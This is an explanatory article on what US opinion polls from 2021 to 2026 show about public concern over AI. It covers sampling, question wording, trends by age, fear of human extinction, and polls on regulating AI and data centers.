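# What polls show about American public concern over AI

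## Who runs the polls, and how sampling and wording change the answers

Pollsters ask samples of Americans how they feel about artificial intelligence (AI), what they expect it to do to jobs and daily life, and what the government should do about it. A few of these polls predate ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022, but several organisations began polling regularly in 2023. Nearly all of the polls show more worry than enthusiasm. The size of the gap depends on who answers and exactly what they are asked, so different figures can all be right. In good national samples from 2026, the share of adults on the negative side is 39% in one poll, 52% in another and 55% in a third, while a different question in the third poll found 80% "concerned".

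### The pollsters

Pew Research Center is a nonpartisan research organisation in Washington, funded mainly by the Pew Charitable Trusts. It asks its AI questions in surveys of the American Trends Panel, a standing group of adults who have agreed to take part. Pew recruits members by drawing household addresses at random from a Postal Service file, writing to each one, and inviting the adult with the next birthday (Pew Research Center, *The American Trends Panel survey methodology*, 2026). In the survey of 22–28 June 2026, 3,488 panelists took part, all but 126 of them online.

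Gallup and Bentley University have run a yearly survey about business since 2022 and have included questions about AI since 2023. The survey uses the Gallup Panel, a group of roughly 100,000 people whom Gallup recruits by choosing phone numbers or addresses at random. Gallup interviewed 3,270 adults for the latest edition on 4–11 May 2026 (Gallup, 2026).

Quinnipiac University, in Connecticut, runs its own polls and still conducts them by telephone. Live interviewers call randomly generated landline and mobile numbers, so each poll reaches a new set of people. Quinnipiac's AI poll of 19–23 March 2026 covered 1,397 adults.

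The Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, jointly pay for the AP-NORC polls. Respondents come from NORC's AmeriSpeak panel, which, like Pew's, is recruited from a sample of addresses. NORC says over 70,000 panelists are available for surveys, but a typical poll includes far fewer. In May 2026, AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 1,117 adults.

YouGov, a British company, instead lets any adult living in the United States join its panel, and members earn points that they can exchange for small sums. Clients such as CBS News pay for many of the surveys, and YouGov's own editorial staff run others. The company usually tries to represent all adults or all adult citizens, but it also surveys registered voters. According to Imagining the Digital Future (2026), a research centre at Elon University, YouGov picks respondents by sample matching. It first draws a random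 sample of the population from existing data, then interviews the panel member who most closely matches each person in that sample.

Unlike all of these, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) is an advocacy group. Daniel Colson founded it "to advocate for ethical oversight of AI", according to its *Poll shows overwhelming concern about risks from AI* (2023), and TIME describes it as a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path". YouGov conducted AIPI's first poll, of 1,001 voters, in July 2023. For *AI Toplines* (2026), AIPI surveyed 1,007 likely voters over web panels on 10–11 June 2026 and took account of whether they had passed attention checks. Likely voters are the people a pollster expects to vote, which excludes non-citizens and habitual non-voters, so AIPI and Pew percentages describe somewhat different populations.

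### Random samples and volunteers

In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a source that covers nearly everyone, so nearly everyone has a known chance of selection. Members of an opt-in panel instead sign themselves up after seeing an advert or following a link, so nobody can work out how likely any given American was to join.

In practice the contrast is less sharp, because Pew selects people at random but only an unusually willing minority of them end up responding. Of the people Pew approaches, 12% answer the recruitment survey, and 74% of those it then invites to join its panel agree. About 40% of those who joined were still active in June 2026, and 86% of the panelists invited to that month's survey completed it. Together, these rates give a cumulative response rate of 3%.

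Pollsters usually correct for unrepresentative samples by weighting responses. If a group makes up 10% of the population but only 5% of respondents, each respondent from that group counts double. Pew weights on age, education, race, religion, party, 2024 vote and several other traits, including whether people volunteer, because people who join panels tend to join other things too. Some error remains after weighting. When Pew checked three probability panels, including its own, against official records, all three overstated turnout in the 2020 election by 8 or 9 points. YouGov's *Methodology* acknowledges that weighting cannot correct for a trait the pollster left out of the weights.

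The margin of error measures only the scatter that comes from interviewing a sample instead of everybody. For a percentage near 50 in a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/*n*). The Annenberg Public Policy Center, at the University of Pennsylvania, interviewed 1,320 adults in summer 2026, which gives a margin of 2.7 points. But weighting makes some people count more than others, and this adds scatter. The survey's "design effect" of 1.67 multiplies the margin by √1.67, which gives the ±3.5 points that Annenberg reports.

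The margin of error for the difference between two separate samples is the square root of the sum of their squared margins, so two polls at ±3 must differ by more than about 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Results for subgroups are also much less precise than results for the whole sample. In the AP-NORC poll of May 2026, the margin was ±3.8 for all adults but ±5.9 for Republicans and ±5.8 for Democrats, so a gap between the parties had to exceed about 8 points. In Pew's larger sample, that threshold is about 4 points.

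Pollsters that use opt-in samples also publish a margin of error, but Gallup, which uses such samples for some of its own work, points out that they violate the statistical assumptions behind the calculation. The published margin is best read as a minimum estimate of the error.

Opt-in samples can give badly wrong results. Max Roser, founder of the data publication Our World in Data, gives an example in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026). One in five of the under-30s in an opt-in poll from December 2023 called the Holocaust a myth. A month later Pew put the identical question to its own panel, and the figure for that age group was 3%.

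Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024) attributes such results to "bogus respondents", who click through a survey as fast as possible to collect the reward. In an earlier experiment with an opt-in sample, 12% of the under-30s said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. Such respondents tend to answer yes regardless of the question, which distorts results most when the true share of yes answers is close to zero. If 15% of a young sample says yes to everything and 3% of the rest sincerely agrees, the poll will show about 18% agreeing.

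The same arithmetic is far kinder to most questions about AI. Take a question with three answers in which 52% of the public would really choose "more concerned", and let 8% of the sample click at random. The poll shows about 50.5%, and nobody would notice. On a yes-or-no policy proposal, 8% of automatic yeses would turn true support of 60% into 63%. (The 15% and the 8% are the shares of young people and of all adults who gave implausibly many yeses in Pew's tests of opt-in samples.)

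YouGov ran the Holocaust poll for *The Economist*, so it is fair to ask what the poll implies for YouGov's AI figures. The political scientist John Sides (2024), in *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson*, argues that it implies rather little. The failure involved a small subgroup and a very sensitive topic. Opt-in polls were more accurate than probability polls in the 2020 presidential election, and Sides rates YouGov above other opt-in firms. He has an interest in defending YouGov, which he uses in his own research, just as Pew has an interest in defending its own probability panel.

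The broadest evidence against opt-in polls is Pew Research Center's *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*. In 2021 Pew gave the same questionnaire to six samples, totaling 29,937 people, and compared the answers with 28 benchmarks from government data. The opt-in samples were off by 5.8 points on average and the probability panels by 2.6. For adults under 30, the opt-in error rose to 11.2 points. Pew did not name the vendors, so it is unclear whether YouGov was among them. The benchmarks were also mostly facts about people's lives, and there is no official record of how worried Americans are about AI to check polls against.

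YouGov's figures for all adults are therefore usable as rough estimates, allowing for several points of error beyond the published margin. Its figures for adults under 30 need support from a probability sample. AIPI also relies on opt-in respondents, but its choice of questions is probably a bigger problem than its sampling.

### What the wording does

Roser's November 2026 article compares the questions in five recent surveys. All five used probability samples, so their quality is roughly constant, which makes the comparison a convenient test of wording. This table shows four of the surveys.

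| Poll (2026) | Subject of the question | Negative | Middle option | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center (2026), June | Feelings about more AI in daily life | 52% | 37% | 9% |
| Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), May | Harm and good that AI does | 39% | 52% | 9% |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), June–July | Impact on the U.S. over 10 years | 39% | 35% | 18% |
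| Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), March | Harm and good in one's own daily life | 55% | none | 34% |

The fifth, an Ipsos survey of 2,545 adults for ABC News and *The Washington Post* from October 2026, found that 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good". In all five surveys, negative views outnumber positive ones.

The Quinnipiac and Gallup questions look the most alike but produce the most different totals. Quinnipiac's interviewers asked people whether, in "your day-to-day life", they "think AI will do more good than harm" or "do more harm than good". People who expected equal amounts of both had to pick a side or decline to answer, and 11% gave no opinion. Gallup asked "In your opinion, does artificial intelligence…?" and let people answer more harm, more good or equal amounts of both, a middle option that 52% chose.

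A middle option makes concern look smaller, at 39% in Gallup's poll compared with 55% in Quinnipiac's, but it also makes opinion look more lopsided. Quinnipiac has about 1.6 negative answers for each positive one, and Gallup has more than four. If the two samples hold similar views, most of the people who would otherwise have said "more good" chose the middle option, but only a minority of those who would have said "more harm" did. People who mildly approve of AI seem more likely to choose a middle option than people who mildly disapprove. Annenberg's results are consistent with this. Its question also has a middle option, but fewer people chose it when they could answer "somewhat positive" or "somewhat negative".

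The polls also ask about different subjects, which can change the answers considerably. Quinnipiac used the same two choices for education, where 64% expected more harm, and for health care, where 45% did. In Annenberg's surveys, 57% expected AI to be good for medical research and 6% expected it to be good for privacy. Gallup's lower figure, however, probably reflects its middle option more than its asking about AI in general. In a November 2025 Fox News poll of voters, reported in *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025), 50% called AI a good thing in day-to-day life but only 37% called it good for society. If people are gloomier about the wider picture, Gallup's broader question should have produced more negative answers than Quinnipiac's, but it produced fewer.

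Results also depend on whether a poll asks about concern and excitement together or separately. Pew asks in a single question whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" leaves people more excited, more concerned, or equally both. Quinnipiac asked about each feeling separately and found 80% very or somewhat concerned and 35% very or somewhat excited. Those add up to 115%, so at least 15% of adults were both concerned and excited, which a headline citing only the 80% would leave out.

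Polls can still be compared over time if the pollster repeats the question. A trend question keeps the same words and the same kind of sample at every date, so any bias from the wording should stay about the same. Pew has changed the wording of its trend question once. The November 2021 version opened with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", and Pew adopted the present wording in December 2022.

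AIPI often uses a forced choice, in which respondents must pick between two stated positions. In a 2024 example that TIME quotes, one position was "taking a careful controlled approach", with a mention of keeping dangerous tools from terrorists, and the other was moving "as fast as possible" to be first. Few people would object to being careful or to keeping dangerous tools from terrorists. Because each position combines several ideas, we can tell which position voters prefer but not which idea persuaded them.

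### Attitudes, policy preferences and salience

The questions in the table all measure attitudes, meaning how people feel about AI or what they expect from it. A policy preference is a view on what the government or companies should do, and it may not follow from a person's attitude. In Annenberg's summer survey, 39% expected AI's impact on the country to be negative, but 68% said the government had done too little to regulate it. So at least 29% of adults wanted more regulation without expecting AI's overall impact to be negative.

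Salience is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. A question about AI alone cannot measure it, so pollsters have to ask people to choose between AI and other issues. For its *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), the polling firm Echelon Insights asked 1,012 likely voters to choose the "biggest issue facing the country today" from a list of 16, and then the second biggest. Someone can be very concerned about AI and want strict laws on it, but still choose other issues, such as the cost of living, for both answers. The results also depend on which issues are listed, because nobody can choose AI if it isn't on the list.

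## Whether concern has risen since 2023

Americans became much more worried about AI between the end of 2022 and the summer of 2023. Overall, they are about as worried now as they were then. Pew, Gallup and YouGov have each repeated a general question about AI since 2023, and all three 2026 results are within 1 point of the first 2023 results, although two of the three dipped in between. Concern among adults under 30 has clearly risen, and so has the share of people who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs.

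Only a few survey questions can show whether concern has risen, because most surveys measure opinion on a single date. Our World in Data's *Data update* calls comparable long-run data on AI opinion rare.

### Pew: more concerned or more excited

Pew Research Center has the longest record, having asked its question about concern and excitement six times. The national figures below come from its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) breaks them down by age.

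| "More concerned than excited" (%) | Nov 2021 | Dec 2022 | Aug 2023 | Aug 2024 | June 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| 18–29 | 31 | 29 | 42 | 39 | 47 | 55 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 34 | 48 | 47 | 48 | 51 |
| 50–64 | 41 | 43 | 59 | 56 | 52 | 47 |
| 65 and over | 43 | 45 | 61 | 59 | 56 | 59 |

Nearly all of the national rise in concern happened in under eight months. Pew ran its December 2022 survey weeks after ChatGPT came out, and by the first week of August 2023 concern had risen 14 points. Pew used the same wording both times, so wording can't explain the rise. The share choosing the middle option fell 10 points, and the share choosing "more excited" fell 5.

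The changes since 2023 are small enough that chance could have produced them. Measured concern rose from 50% in 2025 to 52% in 2026. The 2026 survey of 3,488 adults has a margin of error of ±1.8 points. If the 2025 margin was about the same, the margin on the difference between the two years is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points, which is larger than the 2-point increase. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of half a point to a rise of 4.5 points, and rounding adds a little more uncertainty. They therefore don't show that concern rose, whereas the 14-point jump in 2023 was more than five times the margin.

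Concern has been flat nationally, but between 2023 and 2026 it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Both changes are too big to be chance. Under-30s are roughly a fifth of adults, so their margin of error should be about √5 times the national one, or 4 points, which makes the margin on a change between two surveys nearly 6. The small dip among under-30s in 2024 is within that margin, but the 8-point rises in each of the next two surveys are probably real.

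Many young adults must have changed their minds since 2023. About a quarter of adults under 30 in 2026 were too young for the 2023 survey, but they can't account for most of the rise. Even if 70% of them were more concerned than excited and nobody else had changed, the figure for under-30s would have reached only 49%.

McClain and Park concentrate on the young, but the fall in concern among 50- to 64-year-olds deserves more attention than it has had. In 2023 this group was nearly the most worried of the four age groups, and it is now the least worried. Most of the shift was to the middle option, and only 8% are more excited than concerned, up from 7%.

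Americans aged 50 to 64 have not become more relaxed about AI's effect on employment. Pew has asked twice, in August 2024 and June 2026, what AI will do to the number of U.S. jobs over the next 20 years. The share of this age group expecting fewer jobs went from 69% to 72%, while their general concern fell by 9 points. The share rose from 64% to 71% among all adults, well outside the margin of error, and from 61% to 73% among adults under 30. The share expecting more jobs stayed at 5%.

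### Bentley-Gallup: more harm or more good

In Bentley-Gallup polling, the share of adults who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in both 2024 and 2025, then rose to 39% in May 2026.

The whole fall happened in the first year. Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers a web survey of 5,835 adults from 29 April to 6 May 2024, in which 56% chose the middle option and 13% chose "more good". The 2026 survey had 3,270 respondents, so the simple formula gives a margin of error of about 2 points on the difference between the two surveys, which weighting might raise to 3. The 8-point rise between them is therefore too large to be explained by sampling error.

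Opinion among under-30s also changed differently from opinion among older adults in this poll. The share of under-30s answering "more harm" was 30% in 2023, 27% in 2024, 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026, moving from 10 points below the national figure to 8 above it. If under-30s are a fifth of adults, the share among people aged 30 and over must have been roughly 42% in 2023, 32% in 2024, 30% in 2025 and 37% in 2026, which is up over the past year but still below 2023. Pew's results by age point the same way over the whole period, though Pew found no comparable dip among all adults.

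Trust in businesses has followed a similar course but turned later. The share of Americans who trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly rose from 21% in 2023 to about 23% in 2024 (when 77% had little or no trust) and 31% in 2025, then slipped to 27% in 2026. By this measure, Americans are still slightly less suspicious than they were in 2023. Young adults are again the exception. Their trust fell from 30% to 20% in the last year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%.

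In 2023 and 2024, three-quarters of adults in the survey expected AI to reduce the number of U.S. jobs over the next 10 years. The share was 73% in 2025 and 79% in 2026. The 2026 increase was largest among adults under 30, from 62% to 75%, but the share also rose 9 points among people aged 45 to 59, to 84%.

From 2024 to 2026, the share of Americans calling themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% to 70%, according to Gallup, and the share seeing more harm than good in it also rose. Gallup had found in 2024 that people who said they knew more about AI were generally less concerned, but that difference was a poor guide to how concern would change as more people said they were knowledgeable.

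### Quinnipiac: daily life and one's own job

Quinnipiac's main trend question has no middle option and goes back only to April 2025. When Quinnipiac first asked it, on 3–7 April 2025, 44% of 1,562 adults thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. The second time, in March 2026, 55% of 1,397 adults thought so (Quinnipiac University, 2026).

An 11-point rise is far larger than the combined margin of error. The published margins are ±2.5 and ±3.3 points, which combine to ±4.1. The 2025 margin leaves out the effect of weighting, and including it would bring the combined margin to about ±4.5.

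The 11-point rise in the share expecting more harm was matched by a 4-point fall in "more good", from 38% to 34%, which could be chance, and a 7-point fall in the share with no opinion, from 18% to 11%. Each poll interviewed different people, so the totals can't show that 7% of Americans went from having no view to expecting harm. But the rise is larger than it would be if undecided people had simply picked sides in the usual proportions, because the share expecting more harm also rose among those who gave an opinion, from 54% to 62%.

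Answers to several other questions shifted similarly between the two polls. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64%. The share saying that the people leading AI development don't represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%, while fewer people said they didn't know enough to judge. But the share who felt AI was already affecting their daily lives "a lot" stayed at 21%, so the concern seems to be more about what people expect AI to do than about what they had noticed it doing.

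A third poll, which Quinnipiac University released on 30 September 2026, repeated the daily-life question and found that 53% expected more harm and 34% more good. This was no further rise in concern after the large change of the previous year.

Expectations about jobs rose even faster. In April 2025, 56% thought AI would reduce job opportunities, and in March 2026, 70% did. Workers are calmer about their own positions. Quinnipiac has asked employed people three times how concerned they are that AI may make their job obsolete:

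- in May 2023, 24% were very or somewhat concerned
- in April 2025, 21% were (867 workers)
- in March 2026, 30% were (800 workers)

The margin of error for the difference between the last two polls is about 5.4 points. The 9-point rise exceeds that, and Quinnipiac University described the earlier 3-point fall as "essentially unchanged".

Answers to a similar YouGov question, which asks workers how concerned they are about AI leading to the loss of their job or a cut in their hours or pay, have hardly changed. According to YouGov (2025), 35% were concerned in July 2023, 35% in March 2024, 34% in August 2024 and 35% in June 2025. YouGov's *AI* (2026) reported 36% in a survey of 31 March to 2 April 2026.

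These two series don't necessarily conflict. YouGov's surveys include only about 500 workers each, so they could miss a true rise of up to about 7 points, and Quinnipiac's 9-point rise could easily reflect a true rise of 5 or 6. YouGov's question also covers milder outcomes than obsolescence, so it wouldn't show a change if some workers who already feared shorter hours now fear their jobs will become obsolete, as may have happened. Either way, the evidence that workers are more afraid for their own jobs is much weaker than the evidence that Americans expect fewer jobs overall.

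### Fear of human extinction

YouGov has asked repeatedly how concerned people are that AI "will cause the end of the human race". In its first poll, in April 2023, this question came after one that could have raised concern, because it mentioned the "profound risks to society and humanity" feared by technology leaders who wanted a pause in AI development. YouGov therefore ran a second poll that month, with the pause question moved to the end and AI listed among nine possible causes of extinction. The second poll also let people say first that extinction by AI was impossible, and 10% did. In both polls, 46% were concerned.

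| YouGov poll | Sample | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 adult citizens | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | 36% |
| March 2025 | not stated | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 adult citizens | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | 45% |

The November 2023 figure comes from YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023), and the late 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*. Each poll has a margin of error of 3 to 4 points, so the 10-point fall from April 2023 to late 2024 is too large to be due to chance. The recovery from 37% to 43% is only just large enough to suggest a real change. The 2026 figure is indistinguishable from the first one. The share who were "very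 concerned" also barely changed, at 18% in 2026 compared with 18% and 19% in the two April 2023 polls.

In a September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll, 73% were concerned (38% very, 35% somewhat) that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival", compared with 45% in YouGov's spring poll. The two results aren't directly comparable. Quinnipiac asked about AI that "could potentially threaten" survival, which is a much weaker claim than that AI "will cause" the end of the human race. YouGov also offered "not sure", which 18% chose, while only 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Excluding those people from both polls narrows the gap from 28 points to about 20. Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone, while YouGov used an opt-in panel, and Quinnipiac said its poll followed "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". Some of the difference may be a real increase since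 spring, but one poll with a new question can't show how much.

Neither number measures how many Americans expect AI to wipe out humanity. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% can still be very concerned, because the loss would be total. A commenter in the forum discussion *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* points out that YouGov's wording is ambiguous. Respondents could be reporting how worried they are given how likely they think extinction is, or how bad they think it would be.

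The second poll of April 2023 asked about both likelihood and concern, and possible causes of human extinction ranked differently on the two questions. For example, 62% of respondents thought an act of God was at least somewhat likely to end humanity, but only 42% were concerned about it. For AI the numbers happened to be close, with 44% calling extinction at least somewhat likely and 46% concerned. When a 2026 poll asked registered voters about likelihood, the figure was 27% (discussed two sections below).

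Naming a specific cause also seems to raise concern. In the April 2023 poll, 43% of respondents were concerned about human extinction in general before any causes were mentioned. When then given specific causes, 46% were concerned about extinction by AI and 66% by nuclear weapons, though logically nobody should be more concerned about one cause of extinction than about extinction from any cause. A quarter were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion, and 10% were concerned about all nine causes listed. That 10% could be very anxious people, or it could include people who carelessly answer yes, a known problem in opt-in polls. If it does, the level of concern in each YouGov poll is several points too high, though the trend should be less affected.

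Fear of extinction also followed a different age pattern from everyday concern about AI. In the same poll, 60% of under-30s were concerned about AI ending humanity, twice the share among people aged 65 and over, whereas Pew's survey four months later found the oldest group the most concerned about AI in daily life. The earlier poll used an opt-in sample, so its exact figure for under-30s is doubtful. Young people were also more worried than older people about extinction in general, so their answers probably did not reflect their views of AI alone.

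### Steady growth or two separate rises

American concern about AI has risen since 2021, but not steadily. McClain and Park write that Americans "have become increasingly worried" over the years, and Pew's national series did rise from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2026, but it stopped climbing in 2023. Concern on Bentley-Gallup's harm question and YouGov's extinction question fell before it recovered. Only the under-30s come close to a steady rise, and even their increase since 2023 came after the 2024 surveys.

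The alternative is that concern jumped in 2022–2023, levelled off or dipped until about the start of 2025, and has risen again since. This fits the polls better, though no single series shows all three stages. Only Pew asked the same question before and after the jump, so the evidence for that stage comes from one pollster, though a very good one. The dip appears in Bentley-Gallup and YouGov but not in Pew, possibly because Pew asks how people feel about AI, while Bentley-Gallup asks them to judge its harm and good. Someone can remain uneasy about AI while deciding that it does some good. Pew also offers only three answers, which can't show a concerned person becoming more concerned, so its question may miss some of the recent rise.

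The timing of the new rise is less clear. YouGov's polls suggest an early start, with the share of people expecting AI to have negative effects on society rising from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March 2025, 41% in April and 47% in June. It has been roughly level since, at 49% in January 2026 among the 1,133 citizens in YouGov's *Acceptability of AI Uses* (2026) and 46% that spring. Bentley-Gallup, by contrast, found no increase by its 2025 survey, then an 8-point increase over the following year. Quinnipiac's increase happened sometime between April 2025 and March 2026. These periods overlap enough that the increases could have a common cause, but the polls can't identify one.

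The new rise is most consistent in expectations about jobs. In 2026, Pew, Bentley-Gallup and Quinnipiac each found more people expecting AI to reduce employment than in their previous surveys, by 7, 6 and 14 points respectively. It is less clear whether general concern is still rising. Responses to Quinnipiac's daily-life question didn't change between March and September 2026, while YouGov headlined its report on an *Economist* poll from 18–21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

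## Support for slowing and regulating AI

Polls by both advocacy groups and neutral pollsters find that most Americans want AI to develop more slowly and want companies to meet safety rules. The size of the majority and whether it would support a ban depend heavily on which alternatives a poll offers.

### AIPI's polls of 2023 and 2024

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) published its first poll in August 2023, based on a YouGov survey of 1,001 voters on 18–21 July. In *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches*, AIPI reported that 72% preferred slowing AI development and 8% preferred speeding it up, while 62% were mainly concerned about AI and 21% mainly excited. TIME and other outlets instead reported that 82% wanted to slow it down.

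AIPI's release seems to have combined figures from two separate questions, the 72% from one and the 8% from the other. The release gives only one of the questions, but AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a catalogue of polls, lists both. On one question, 82% chose "We should go slowly and deliberately" after reading brief arguments, and 8% chose "We should speed up development". On the other, 72% wanted to slow the development and deployment of AI and 12% wanted to speed up both, so the correct ratio is still six to one.

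Fewer voters supported a specific way of slowing AI down. In the same survey, 49% supported a legally enforced pause on advanced AI research and 25% opposed it.

Support also varied with the question in the next few polls by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI). In its *Poll* of 13 December 2023, 1,222 people read a description of the European Union's AI Act, a law with stricter rules for riskier uses of AI. Of these, 48% thought the EU should pass it, 13% thought it should not, and 39% took neither side. But 64% wanted similar testing requirements in the United States, so the general idea was more popular than the law itself.

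In March 2024, the AI Policy Institute asked 1,114 people about five examples of "dual-use" models, which can do both good and harm. *Voters Favor Caution with Dual-Use AI* reports that no more than 8% wanted companies to develop any of them freely. For a model that could help people live longer but also create biological weapons, 60% wanted slow, regulated development and 33% wanted nobody ever to develop it. For one that could write elegantly but also send scam emails, 51% wanted nobody ever to develop it. ChatGPT can do both of those things, but it's doubtful that half of voters wanted to abolish it. Respondents were probably weighing only the benefit and harm described, and thought the harm of scams outweighed the benefit of elegant writing.

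A June 2024 poll of 1,040 Americans asked about competition with China. One question, which TIME quoted, made respondents choose between moving as fast as possible and a careful approach, whose description mentioned terrorists. Three-quarters of Republican voters and three-quarters of Democratic voters chose the careful approach. In another question, both options included a strategic goal. Half of respondents wanted the U.S. to use its lead to stop any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing, while 23% wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible to gain a decisive advantage over China.

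### Standards, a ban or no regulation

AIPI's survey of 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 included three forced choices about the most advanced AI, each pairing two of these policies:

- **Mandatory standards:** companies must build in safeguards against extreme risks, including bioweapons and AI evading human control.
- **A ban:** building systems more powerful than today's becomes illegal "for the time being", until research proves them safe.
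- **No regulation:** users bear all responsibility for illegal activity, and the companies that make the models face no additional rules.

AIPI had asked similar questions of 1,228 people in January 2025, as the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025) shows.

| Choice offered | January 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards or no regulation | 73% to 7% | 78% to 8% |
| Standards or a ban | 58% to 20% | 66% to 21% |
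| A ban or no regulation | 48% to 18% | 63% to 17% |

In the 2026 results, 63% of voters chose a ban on more powerful AI when the alternative was no regulation, but only 21% chose the same ban when the alternative was mandatory standards. At least two-thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation must therefore have stopped choosing it once standards were available. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) interprets the result more as a rejection of the unregulated option than as a call for prohibition.

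The same caution applies to the 78% for standards, because the alternative was no new rules for AI companies. Majorities for oversight were somewhat smaller on the survey's other questions, which offered milder alternatives. Voters preferred required safety reviews to voluntary ones by 65% to 22%, and a formal review process to light-touch oversight by 68% to 20%. The 78% shows that voters strongly prefer standards to no new rules, but not how strict they want the standards to be.

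It's also unclear whether support for a ban has grown. The 15-point rise since January 2025 is larger than chance would explain, but the share who were unsure fell from 34% to 20%, and support for no regulation barely changed. The 2026 survey covered likely voters and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. Both changes could have produced a sample with firmer opinions.

### The data-center example

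AIPI also asked three questions about building data centers, the large computing facilities that run AI, in the respondent's own community. When the choice was between a ban on data centers and data centers with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose the ban and 21% chose the data centers. When the ban was worded identically but the alternative was data centers with AI guardrails, 38% chose the ban and 47% chose the data centers.

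Support for the same ban was 57% when the alternative was unregulated data centers and 38% when the alternative was regulated ones. Both figures are accurate, but a town council can't tell from either one alone how many residents want to keep data centers out. At least 19% of voters chose the ban only when the alternative was unregulated. These voters may prefer a regulated data center to none but still want a ban if the data center would be unregulated.

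The AI Policy Institute's press release, *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026), argues that opposition depends less on data centers themselves than on whether they come with rules, and that guardrails win them majority support. But the 47% support for regulated data centers is short of a majority, and they won one, 73% to 6%, only in the third question, which didn't let people reject data centers altogether. If people answered consistently, two-thirds of those who would keep out unregulated data centers would keep out regulated ones too. The guardrails in the question covered AI safety and job protections, which wouldn't address objections to the building or its electricity use.

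Other pollsters got different answers by describing data centers differently. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026), conducted in May, described them as supporting remote work, telehealth and streaming, and did not mention AI. It found that 49% favored a new data center in their community and 40% opposed one. *Data Center National Polling* (2026), a July poll of 2,202 registered voters for the advocacy group ARI, offered three positions. Stronger rules, including disclosure of energy use, were chosen by 42% of respondents, while 29% chose limiting construction and 14% chose supporting it. ARI's headline figure, that 71% want "stronger rules or limits on construction", combines people who accept data centers with people who don't.

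### Objections to AIPI's polling

AIPI campaigns for the policies it asks about, and it wrote in its launch release of the need to "both gauge and shape public opinion". An advocate can influence poll results without falsifying anything, by choosing which topics to cover and which risks to mention. For example, AIPI's 2026 questionnaire repeatedly mentions bioweapons but never describes how AI might benefit medicine.

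AIPI replies that it publishes its full wording, usually includes the opponents' case and tests several framings. Across eight questions about federal oversight in June 2026, support ranged from 59% to 78%. These results are good evidence that the majority did not depend on one slanted question, but they do less to show that AIPI chose the arguments fairly, since it wrote both sides of all eight questions.

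Another objection is that people tend to agree with whatever statement they are shown. AIPI's three agree-or-disagree statements received the highest support in the survey:

- 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch"
- 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure it is addressed
- 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it

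None of the statements mentions a downside or an opposing argument. The second also combines a claim about the risk with a request to Congress. These proposals may really be more popular than the others, but the format probably raised their measured support by some points.

Most respondents probably know little about the AI policies that pollsters ask about. In a January 2025 poll, 39% were unsure whether they favored creating a foundation to support the federal standards agency, even after reading what the agency did. Those who do give an opinion may be responding mainly to the pollster's description.

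AIPI also uses opt-in panels. It says it paid YouGov in 2023 to repeat some of its questions with identical wording, and that the results matched closely. The comparison is useful evidence about AIPI's sampling, although YouGov's panel is also opt-in. It isn't evidence against criticism of the questions, because both surveys used the same ones.

### Rival polls on a California bill

Two polls from August 2024 show how much a poll's description of a bill can affect support for it. California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of advanced AI to conduct safety tests and made them liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken precautions. The AI Policy Institute's *Poll* of 4–5 August found 65% of Californians in favor and 25% against. Days later, Bold Decision surveyed 1,005 likely voters in the state and found 28% in favor and 46% against. The California Chamber of Commerce,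 which opposed the bill, promoted that result.

Bold Decision's questionnaire, printed in Rosenblatt's *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (2024), explains most of the difference. In one question, Bold Decision told people that AI could create up to 11 million jobs in California within five years. In the next, it said the bill would create an agency to decide how AI models could be developed, and could make small startups pay "tens of millions of dollars in fines" for not implementing "orders from state bureaucrats". It also said companies might leave the state. The question about the bill didn't mention safety tests or give any argument for the bill.

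The AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (July 2024) used fairer wording. It described the bill's safety tests and liability provisions, then gave both sides' arguments, including the charge that supporters were "fear mongering". It found 59% in favor and 20% against.

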